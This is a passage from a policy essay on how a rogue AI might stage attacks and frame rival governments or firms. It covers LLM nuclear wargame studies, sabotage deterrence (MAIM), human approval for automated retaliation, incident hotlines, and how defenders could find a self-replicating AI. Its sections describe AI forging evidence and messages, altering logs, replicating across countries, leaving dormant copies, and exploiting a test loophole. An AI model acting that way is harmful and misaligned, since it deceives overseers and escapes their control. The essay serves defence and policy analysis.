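GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost every time, and its typical peak was 175 on an escalation scale that ends at 1,000, which is nuclear posturing. When the scenario set a time limit, its typical peak was 900, beyond the threat of an all-out nuclear strike, and it won 75% of its games. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a slightly less extreme choice. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from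 that of other features of those scenarios. If the deadlines did cause the change, a rogue AI could make a restrained model aggressive by convincing it that time was running out.

The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A model that escalated under those rules may just have been playing well. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

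*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate questions instead of a back-and-forth game, which allowed it to collect far more data. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varies which real country the model is advising and how the question describes the danger. Eight models answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, though they recommended actual use in less than 2%. The average rate of recommending either threats or use was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States.

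The models' inconsistency is the most useful finding for anyone considering letting a model recommend retaliation. All five runs of a model gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asks only once can't tell whether the next answer would be the opposite. Asking five times is an easy precaution, but agreement doesn't prove that the advice is safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

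Small changes in presentation can also affect whether a model recommends escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises a country that has the only nuclear weapons and must make its final move after nine fixed rounds of rising tension. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute between allies over Greenland, found that models escalated much less when the prompt framed the dispute in terms of norms. Careful instructions might therefore help a government limit escalation, but a rogue AI could undermine them if it has written some of the alerts and messages that the model reads along with them.

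These experiments can show that a kind of behaviour exists and what triggers it, but not how often it would happen in a real crisis, with different models, instructions and people in the room. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, although Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The benchmark's fixed options also leave out private messages to the other side and requests for more information, which a sensible official would try first after a suspicious incident. Neither Rivera's game nor Payne's has a hidden third party, so we can still only guess how models would respond to a frame-up.

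### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states should deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

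*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. The rivals couldn't rely on its promise to behave, so they would want to stop it before it built one. They could do so because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, which are hard to hide or bury, and on a fragile supply of chips. States will therefore be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. MAIM is meant to make this less chaotic through agreed steps of escalation, talks about which projects are intolerable, and ways to verify what each side is doing.

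A rogue AI could try to abuse this arrangement by damaging Arden's data centre and planting evidence that Belmar did it, or by forging evidence that Belmar is close to superintelligence so that Arden attacks. This is an inference, since neither the proposal's defenders nor its critics directly discuss staged sabotage.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, come closest to addressing faked evidence of who carried out an attack. They argue that nuclear deterrence worked partly because everyone would know who had launched the missiles. An advanced AI, they warn, could imitate another nation's code and methods, and an AI with no clear operator might itself be the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to the wrong standard. They argue that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, which requires identifying the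 attacker, while MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it succeeds. A government that expects its project to be sabotaged therefore has reason to hold back from it, even if it would never learn who was responsible.

That answers the objection about deterrence, but it doesn't help much with a frame-up. Arden still has to decide what to do after its data centre fails, and it will want someone to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that when other communication has failed, early acts of sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. It then matters a great deal who sent the warning, because a rogue AI could send one in Belmar's name, and Belmar might not know about it.

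Anonymous sabotage between states would make it easier for a rogue AI to exploit their mutual suspicion. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists possible Chinese actions against American AI projects, including covertly hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables. If states did this regularly, a rogue AI's sabotage would hardly stand out, and nobody would believe a government that denied responsibility.

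Forged evidence of a rival's progress is probably the more dangerous trick. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how even an honest mistake about a rival's progress could start a conflict. In its scenario, American analysts see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that it is racing ahead, and set off sabotage plans, which might be automatic, and China retaliates. Each side may also decide to strike first because it thinks the other is about to. To start such a conflict, a rogue AI would only need to supply the misleading evidence.

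Hendrycks and Khoja respond that faulty intelligence would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would make mistakes less likely. They have a point, because without agreed rules a frightened government might skip sabotage and start a war. They also think that the last stage before superintelligence would take months or years. If so, a government has time to check a report before acting on it, and has no good reason to automate the sabotage.

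Part of the proposal would help a rogue AI more directly. MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, so the proposal advises against some ways of hardening them. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want to avoid the highest level of cyber security so that rivals can observe AI projects. A rogue AI could use the same weaknesses to steal a model, plant evidence, or stage an attack.

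It's unclear whether MAIM will ever take hold. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then carry out sabotage that causes a delay of at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clear red line and a credible threat.

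Two alternatives from RAND researchers rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare counters to whatever an adversary develops. Resilience suits the problem of a rogue AI better than MAIM does. A country that can lose a data centre without disaster has a lower *D*, so it can wait until it knows who was responsible.

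### Practical limits on automated response

A government can let its defender AI act freely inside the government's own network while tightly controlling what the AI does elsewhere. The following arrangement is a suggestion based on the arguments above, and no government is known to have tested it against a rogue AI.

| Measure | Who decides | Safeguard | Price if the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
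| Block traffic, isolate machines and cancel passwords in one's own network | The defender AI | Blocks expire after an hour unless a person renews them | Some legitimate users lose service |
| Ask a hosting company abroad to suspend a server | An officer on duty | The company checks the request | Minutes to days of delay |
| Disable a server abroad in a way that can be undone | A senior official on call, who sees the raw evidence | A cap on the number of servers, and a pause after each use | The server keeps attacking until the official approves |
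| Destroy data or equipment abroad | Ministers | A second team reviews the evidence | Punishment comes late, which seldom matters |

Automatic blocking is worth keeping because some attacks spread too fast for people to respond. NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017, reportedly took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. The only useful response in that time would have been to isolate the bank's own machines. Retaliating would have achieved little, because the malware was spreading by itself. Britain and the United States did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018.

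The threshold formula helps to show how slow approval lowers the threshold for striking. Suppose an attack does 1 unit of damage a minute until someone disables the server behind it, and approval takes 20 minutes. Waiting then allows 20 units of damage. With *W* still at 9, the threshold falls to 9/29, or 31%, and a government might reasonably strike on thin evidence. If blocking inside the network prevents 90% of the damage, waiting allows only 2 units and the threshold rises to 82%. If an official can also decide within five minutes, waiting allows 0.5 units and the threshold is 95%. So a government that spends money on its internal defences and on keeping a competent official on duty overnight can be much more careful about whom it strikes.

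Approval is little protection if the official says yes without checking the evidence. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may rely so heavily on an AI's advice that the AI is in effect making the decision. The official should see the logs as well as the AI's summary of them, and should know which other suspects the investigators considered. It would also help if refusing were easy, and the system should treat an unanswered call as a no.

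A cap limits the damage from a bad decision but doesn't end a quarrel. In the example with a gain of 1.3, a cap of 2 takes effect in the third round, and both sides then keep retaliating at 2 indefinitely. A pause can end the quarrel, because a side that stops responding for a while has a gain of zero, which makes the product of the two sides' gains zero. Five seconds was enough in Chicago, where an exchange could impose the halt on everybody. Governments would need hours, and each would have to impose the pause on itself.

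Reversible measures lower *W*, so a government can use them on weaker evidence. Disabling a server and keeping a copy of its contents is better than wiping it. But a reversible measure can still do lasting harm. Belmar could have switched the servers in Arden back on within an hour, and patients would still have missed their appointments. A defender AI's owner should find out what else a machine abroad does before disabling it, and if the owner can't find out, it should assume that disabling the machine would do serious harm.

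Rivals may exploit a side that holds back, as they did with GPT-5.2 in the games without deadlines, where opponents learned that they could pressure it. But the rules of those games gave a player no way to protect its territory except by matching the other side's escalation. On a real network, a defender can also block attacks. If it blocks them well, an attacker gains little from its reluctance to retaliate, and the defender can still retaliate once it is sure.

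Governments also have to decide how much to reveal about these limits. If Belmar announces that its machines will never strike abroad without a person's approval, Arden has less reason to fear a sudden attack and to set its own systems to strike at the first sign of one. Arden may not believe the announcement, but Belmar loses little by making it. Publishing the exact caps would be a mistake, though, because an attacker could then stay just below them.

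### What firms can do

Firms have fewer ways to retaliate. In most countries, it is a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission, generally even in retaliation. In the United States, members of Congress introduced bills in 2017 and 2019 that would have allowed a limited form of hacking back, but neither passed. Dunmore may block Corvo's traffic from its own network, but it may not break into Corvo's servers to shut down whatever is attacking it. A firm that runs a defender AI should make sure the AI can't break into other firms' servers either, since the AI's owner would be held responsible.

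A cloud company can still suspend a customer, and an AI company can still close an account that seems to be running an attack. Cutting off access is fast and easy to reverse, so it doesn't require much certainty. But a rogue AI could stage abuse from a rival firm's account to get that firm thrown off a service it depends on. Suspending only the account involved and telling its owner at once would limit the harm. The provider's security team should also stay in contact with the rival's, so that the two can compare evidence.

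Courts can authorise more. Microsoft has often obtained court orders to take over internet addresses that criminals were using. In 2014 it took over addresses belonging to a company called No-IP because some of No-IP's customers were spreading malware. This also cut off legitimate customers, millions of them according to No-IP. A judge's approval did not prevent the mistake, but the damage was limited because the measure was reversible and Microsoft returned the addresses within days.

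Suing the suspected attacker is slower than retaliating, which is partly an advantage. The firm has to set out its evidence, the other side gets a chance to answer, and in some countries the court can order both sides to hand over records, which might reveal an impostor.

A public accusation is the easiest response to make and the hardest to take back. It can also commit people who had no part in it. If Dunmore accuses Corvo by name, newspapers in Belmar will report that Arden attacked the country, and ministers will have to respond. Like a government unsure who attacked it, Dunmore would do better to publish the details without the name. It should also warn Belmar's ministers first, because Arden will probably assume that their government approved the statement, even if nobody there had seen it.

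## Asking the rival, and knowing when to believe the answer

Pausing automated responses does little good unless somebody uses the time to contact the other side. In the invented case, nobody did, and each government acted without knowing what the other knew.

### The first message

The first message should state what the sender saw, name the systems involved, ask whether the rival has lost control of anything, and propose what both sides will refrain from doing in the meantime. Belmar's duty officer might have sent this at half past two:

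> At 01:50 an intruder entered a data centre in Belmar through twelve servers in Arden (list attached). At 02:10 our defensive system disabled those servers. We have stopped the system from acting abroad and can restore the servers now. We do not know who was behind the intrusion. Has anyone in Arden lost control of an AI system, or had code or passwords stolen? Please save the servers' logs before repairing anything. We will take no action outside our own networks before 08:30 and ask you to do the same. Please confirm receipt within 15 minutes and reply by 04:30 with what you know, even if that is nothing.

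Belmar may not want to admit that its system struck Arden's servers. But Arden will notice within minutes that its hospitals can't book appointments, and if Belmar admits the strike, Arden will also learn that a machine was reacting to something.

The message doesn't ask whether Arden did it, because the answer would be no either way. It asks about things that leave records.

It also lets Arden reply that it doesn't know yet. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to recognise its own agents' part in it, and a government knows less about its firms' systems than the firms do. Arden can say "We ordered nothing and are checking whether a system got away from us", which will still be true if it later finds a runaway system. If it says "This had nothing to do with Arden" and that soon proves false, Belmar won't believe its next message.

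The promise to hold off should be brief and leave both sides free to block traffic on their own networks. A rogue AI that learned of the promise would have a reason to stage a second attack during the pause, to make it seem that the rival had broken its word. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand to respond to any new incident during the pause by first sending another message.

### The American-Chinese incident channel

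Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 that the United States and China should have a line of this kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan earlier that week, on 20 September, and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

The published terms are very short. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used nearly the same wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight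 Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) but called the technology AI, although the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term. The ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The mood was friendly, but the dispute over AI chips remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

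According to Bessent, the summit's main result for AI was an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", but doesn't explain what they are. No public account of the summit seems to report that the incident channel is open or to describe a separate session of the dialogue.

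The agreement on human involvement should help a little, since a person who must approve an attack can ask the other side a question first. But the word "major" probably excludes acts like the one in Belmar, where a defender AI disabled some servers.

Several basic points about the channel are still open. It was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States originally proposed it for incidents that count as national security threats, but the fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). As of 17 November, public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert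 Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Neither government has published a deadline for replies.

What triggers contact between rivals matters most when a rogue AI is framing one of them. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That would cover a runaway system whose owner has noticed it, but not the break-in at Dunmore, where neither government thought its own model had done anything wrong. In a case like Dunmore, the victim needs a right to ask its rival about an incident it can't explain, and the rival needs a duty to reply.

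Some Chinese scholars share this concern. One, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, warns that others could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, makes a similar point about cyber incidents involving AI. Scholars don't run the channel, but their interest suggests that a rule for unexplained incidents would have some support in China.

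American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of who staffed it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. An incident desk needs both kinds of people on each side, and they should be career staff who will stay on after an election.

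Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body with regular meetings and a narrow scope. One of their models is the agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. This model is sensible but fragile. China suspended those talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

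### How earlier lines worked in practice

In July 1970, at arms talks in Vienna, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov privately suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union make a pact against "provocative" attacks, in which another country tried to start a war between them. The two governments would warn each other of any such plan and, if an attack came anyway, would act together against the culprit.

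Washington declined because the obvious third country was China. President Nixon was quietly trying to improve relations with Beijing, and the pact would have looked like an alliance against China. The pact might also have alarmed Britain and France, which had their own nuclear weapons.

A pact against rogue AIs should be easier to sign than one against a state, because a rogue AI has no government to offend, but it still runs on servers in some country. If two great powers promised to act jointly against rogue AIs anywhere, smaller states would worry that their own data centres might be targeted, and either power could call a system rogue because it was inconvenient. It is probably better to promise only to share warnings and evidence, and to decide on joint action case by case.

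In September 1971, the two superpowers signed an agreement about accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. Either could ask the other for information. The word "unexplained" is worth copying into any AI agreement, because it lets a government report an incident before it knows who is responsible.

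The agreement's results are hard to judge, because there seems to be no public record of either side reporting a nuclear accident under it. That may only mean that nothing serious enough happened. The agreement also required advance notice of some missile launches, a practice that became routine under later treaties. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. Officers soon spotted the mistake, but Moscow apparently learned of it from the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The agreement did not clearly cover false alarms that one side had already recognised. An AI agreement should cover them, because a rival would want to know that the other side's defender AI had nearly retaliated.

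A hotline can also fail because one side won't answer. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers. Although the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008, China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Chinese officials have sometimes argued that such safeguards encourage the other side to take risks, and they have withdrawn contact when relations were bad. An incident channel run this way would be closed when it was most needed. Rivals should agree that duty officers will answer regardless of what their leaders are doing, and that answering is not a concession.

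The day before the shootdown, China had said that the balloon was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials were sure it was for spying and dismissed the whole account. Months later General Mark Milley, the top American officer, said that high winds had probably pushed it over the United States. So part of China's explanation may well have been true, but Americans rejected it because they didn't believe the rest. A government that has lost control of a secret system may also be tempted to tell the truth about the accident and lie about what the system was for.

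In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send cyber warnings through the round-the-clock centres that already exchanged their nuclear notifications. On 31 October 2016 the United States used this channel to tell Russia that it had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems, and that it regarded such meddling as unacceptable. *The Washington Post* later reported that Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election on 8 November, with a denial.

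The Obama administration had no way to make Russia answer sooner, and it learned almost nothing from the denial. The message may still have been useful as a warning. No cyber attack disrupted the voting, but nobody outside the Russian government can say whether the message helped prevent one.

### What a denial is worth

A bare denial is weak evidence because guilty and innocent governments both issue them. Suppose Belmar thinks it 60% likely that Arden ordered the attack. Suppose also that Arden would deny it 95% of the time if guilty and always if innocent. Arden's denial then lowers Belmar's estimate only to 0.6 × 0.95 divided by (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1), or about 59%.

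An answer is informative only if an innocent rival is much more likely to give it than a guilty one. The table repeats the calculation for some other answers, using invented probabilities and starting from 60% each time.

| What Arden does | Chance if it ordered the attack | Chance if it didn't | Belmar's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 95% | 100% | 59% |
| Claims that someone stole its code, with no evidence | 50% | 40% | 65% |
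| Doesn't answer by the deadline | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| Stops the activity within the hour | 40% | 70% | 46% |
| Produces a report of the theft from months earlier | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Hands over logs that clear it and that match details Belmar held back | 5% | 50% | 13% |

An unsupported claim of theft makes Arden look slightly worse, because it is such a convenient excuse. The claim becomes persuasive when Arden backs it with evidence that Belmar could use against Arden. Corvo's report from the spring would reveal that Arden's defender AI had a security flaw, and which parts of the code a thief now has. A guilty government would be reluctant to invent such a report, and would have had to start months before the attack.

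A rival's silence should count as only weak evidence of guilt. Even if the rival is innocent, its officials may be asleep or arguing over who is allowed to reply. If Belmar treated a missed deadline as a confession, a rogue AI could make an innocent rival look guilty just by delaying messages.

The most useful answers are records that the victim can check against its own. Belmar should give Arden the server addresses and times it needs for its search, but hold back other details, such as how much data moved in each minute. If Belmar sends everything, a guilty Arden can forge logs to match.

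In the invented case, the rogue system was running in Dunmore's data centre, so Arden's logs could show that the commands reached the servers in Arden from inside Belmar. Belmar's officials would probably take this for an insolent lie. But records from the telephone company that carries Dunmore's traffic would show the same connections at the same minutes, and Arden could hardly have known those details unless its logs were real. Belmar's investigators could then ask which of Dunmore's customers had been sending that traffic, and find the sham film-rendering company.

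Both sides can also make it possible to detect later changes to their logs. Software can reduce a file to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters the file. If each government sends the other the hashes of its logs in the first hour, it can hand over the logs themselves days later, and the other side can confirm that nobody has edited them in between. This doesn't help if the logs were already false when they were hashed. A guilty government could have fabricated them, or a rogue AI on the servers could have altered them.

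Help in stopping the activity is weaker evidence than good records, since a government that ordered an attack might willingly end it once it had what it wanted. That help is still worth asking for first, because Belmar benefits when the attack stops, whether or not it believes Arden.

A rival's earlier conduct should change the figures in the table. If a government has reported several embarrassing accidents of its own before anyone else found them, it has shown that it doesn't always deny, so its denial is stronger evidence. This gives governments a reason to report small incidents through the channel, even those the other side would never have noticed.

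The table distinguishes only between cases where Arden gave an order and cases where it didn't. If Belmar believes that Arden gave no order, it still has to find out whether the cause was overreach, a runaway system or an outsider. A government could also truthfully say it gave no order when its own officers had hidden one from it.

### Talking without giving away secrets

Each side has reasons to keep quiet. When Belmar describes an intrusion, it reveals what its sensors can see. When Arden admits that a system got loose, it reveals a weakness and perhaps a secret project. Arden may also suspect that there was no incident and that Belmar is asking questions in order to spy.

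The victim can avoid this by sending only what a guilty rival would already know. Belmar could send Arden a list of the Arden servers used in the attack and when they were used. If Arden carried out the attack, it already knows what is on the list. If it didn't, it learns that someone is misusing its machines, which Belmar should want it to know. Belmar can keep secret how it noticed the attack.

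Arden can keep its answers equally narrow. It only has to check whether any of its defender AIs used these twelve servers that night, without listing them all. If even the list of addresses is sensitive, a technique called private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. Governments would need to use it carefully, because a party that suspects a particular address can add it to its own list and see whether it matches.

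The rivals should also agree in advance that what they say on the channel stays private unless both consent, and that reporting an accident doesn't mean accepting legal blame. But a government could use this secrecy to protect a careless firm from the public, so the agreement should cover only what the rivals owe each other, and firms should still have to report to their regulators.

When the Washington-Moscow hotline was set up in 1963, neither side wanted to show the other its best cipher machines. Instead, they used a commercial Norwegian device and secured the messages with random keys on paper tape, which each side delivered through its embassy.

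### If a rogue AI attacks the channel

A rogue AI that wanted two rivals to quarrel would have good reason to forge messages between them. A human hoaxer seems to have done this in November 2008, during the attacks on Mumbai. A caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert, according to the newspaper *Dawn*. Pakistani officials said the caller ID showed a number belonging to India's foreign ministry, but a caller can fake that. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, eventually reached Mukherjee, who said he had made no threat.

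AI makes the voice easy to fake as well. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers. Neither impostor had to break into a secure line, because the victims took calls or messages on ordinary ones.

The first protection is a line that both sides can authenticate, and a rule that no threat or confession counts until it arrives over that line. Officials should exchange the encryption keys by hand, as the hotline's operators did, and keep the machines off every other network, because a rogue AI that controls the duty officer's computer doesn't need to break the encryption. Messages should be in writing, in the sender's own language. A person should translate anything that names a culprit or threatens action, since a translation that drops a "not" could do as much harm as a forged message.

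Officers who know each other can provide a check that keys can't. If they speak every week about routine matters and meet once or twice a year, they can notice when a colleague sounds wrong and ask about something from the last meeting. A rogue AI that has read the minutes could answer that question, so it is best to ask about something nobody wrote down. Firms can do this more easily than states. For example, the security chiefs of Corvo and Dunmore could exchange numbers at a conference, provided their lawyers have agreed beforehand on what they may tell each other if one calls at night.

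Rivals also need a second route, such as an embassy or a third country that both of them trust. Rice filled that role in 2008. If the first line goes dead, the officers should switch to the second and draw no conclusion from the silence. They should also use it to confirm any message that would justify a drastic step, even though this takes time. The second route protects them only if it doesn't share the first one's weak points. Two lines that run through the same telephone exchange, or two offices that use the same AI translator, may fail together. The early hotline had a radio link as a backup to its cable, which a farmer in Finland once cut while ploughing.

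A rogue AI might make the channel useless without breaking it. It could stage dozens of small incidents, so that officers on each side have to answer so many questions that they stop taking them seriously. Limiting the number of alerts would be a mistake, because a real one might come after the limit is reached. The two sides would do better to sort alerts by harm and collect the minor ones in a daily message, where officers on both sides may notice that the incidents look alike.

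The hardest case is an honest officer with false information. Suppose Arden's officer asks Arden's defender AI whether it crossed the border, but the rogue system has already altered that AI's records. The officer then sends a sincere and properly authenticated answer that is wrong. Officers should therefore explain how they know what they report. "The firm's engineers checked the machines by hand" deserves more trust than "our system reports no activity", and an officer who has only the system's report should say so.

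## Closing the gaps in which a rogue AI could shelter

A rival's honest answer does little to help if the rogue AI is running somewhere that nobody has searched. In the invented case, the rogue system had rented servers in Dunmore's data centre for four months before it staged an attack, and distrust between Arden and Belmar was already protecting it.

Distrust leaves three kinds of gap: networks that a defender may not enter, warnings that rivals don't share, and warnings that they don't believe. Corvo's engineers would have recognised their own stolen code, but they had no right to search a data centre in Belmar. Corvo also told nobody in Belmar about the theft. If it had, Belmar might have decided that Arden was preparing an alibi for an attack of its own.

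Even allies can learn of an incident late, as Australia did when OpenAI's agents broke into one of its government websites. Disbelief is harder to document, but it already affects general warnings about AI. According to Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing has dismissed some of these warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. The column also mentions that Frontier Security, an American firm, found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploiting a loophole in a closed test environment. A Chinese official could easily dismiss such a finding as commercial rivalry, even if it was correct.

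### What a rogue AI needs to keep running

Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI outside human control would depend on data centres, networks, power, factories and robots to operate on a global scale. Just to hide, it would need less: computers that can run it, money to rent them or stolen access to them, and accounts with the companies it deals with.

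In 2024, METR analyzed "rogue replication", in which AI agents copy and support themselves without human help. It judged that capable agents could plausibly earn money through crimes such as email scams, obtain chips, and hide most of their machines. It found no decisive barrier to their doing this on a large scale. METR was reasoning about future systems, though, and had not observed any AI doing this.

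In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tested models on the separate steps of autonomous replication. The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but it struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) compared RepliBench with another 2025 study that had conflicting results, and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". Neither study showed an AI sustaining itself against realistic obstacles, and the models tested in both are now obsolete.

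Newer tests have found more dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described models as unable to reliably complete key steps, including passing the identity checks that cloud companies use. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that models could do both in tests. It also cites an estimate that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, so February's assessment is probably out of date. Still, there seems to be no public record of an AI supporting itself for months on machines it found for itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on OpenAI's own computers, which OpenAI could switch off.

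How hard a rogue AI is to find depends heavily on where it can run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) contrasts an easy case, in which the AI has reached only a few data centres, with a hard one, in which many copies run on people's home computers. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of chips that nobody monitors. If so, a country with lax data centres could shelter a rogue AI even if it has no advanced AI industry.

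### The cost of one missing partner

Suppose a rogue AI has one copy in each of ten countries, and each country has a 90% chance of finding the copy on its territory. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one government won't cooperate and the chance of finding the copy there falls to 10%, the chance of finding all ten falls to 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 4%.

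The other nine countries can't make up for this. If each of them raised its chance from 90% to 99%, the overall chance would reach only 9%. Raising the reluctant country's chance from 10% to 50% would bring it to 19%. An official may therefore gain more from a modest arrangement with the most difficult partner than from perfecting arrangements with friendly countries.

The searches may not be independent. If all ten countries use the same search method, they will tend to succeed or fail together. If ten searches each had a 90% chance of success and always succeeded or failed together, they would find every copy 90% of the time. But the chance of finding every copy can never exceed the weakest search's chance of success, so if one country has a 10% chance, the total is at most 10% however closely the searches are linked. Links between the copies can also hurt the defenders, because a copy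 that notices another has gone silent may move before anyone reaches it.

The result is very different if the copies need each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. Dubber and Lazar describe how an AI could run in pieces on machines in different regions, with spares in case some fail. The table uses the same search figures to give the chance that defenders stop the AI altogether.

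| What the rogue AI needs to keep running | All ten countries search well | One country barely searches |
|---|---|---|
| Any one full copy | 35% | 4% |
| Any four of ten pieces | 99% | 95% |
| All ten pieces | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

For this reason, a rogue AI would presumably prefer to run full copies of itself, if it could find machines big enough. Dubber and Lazar add that an AI split across scattered machines would be slow and would have trouble coordinating its pieces over poor connections. Defenders should look for anything the copies share, such as a payment account or stolen passwords. Freezing a shared account might stop a copy in a country that refuses to search for it.

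Searching again also helps if the first search missed copies by chance. A second, equally good search of all ten countries would then raise the chance of finding every copy from 35% to 90%. It would help much less if the first search missed a copy because of a blind spot that the second one shares. Gruetzemacher warns that a rogue AI might leave dormant copies behind, and that lifting emergency measures before removing them would put everyone back where they started.

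### How rivals worked together against Conficker

The best precedent for closing such gaps is the campaign against Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected machine tried to contact 250 web addresses a day for instructions. The worm generated these addresses with a formula, so its author could predict them and needed to register only one to send orders to millions of machines. Researchers worked out the formula and started registering the addresses first.

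The Conficker Working Group, formed in early 2009, brought together organisations from countries that were not all on good terms. Its members included Microsoft, the Finnish firm F-Secure and the Russian firm Kaspersky. Its public announcement also named CNNIC, which runs China's .cn addresses. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that getting China's help was easier than expected. The Chinese authorities blocked the relevant addresses themselves and kept the resulting data on their own servers. Attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict in the group, but the blocking could go ahead without data sharing.

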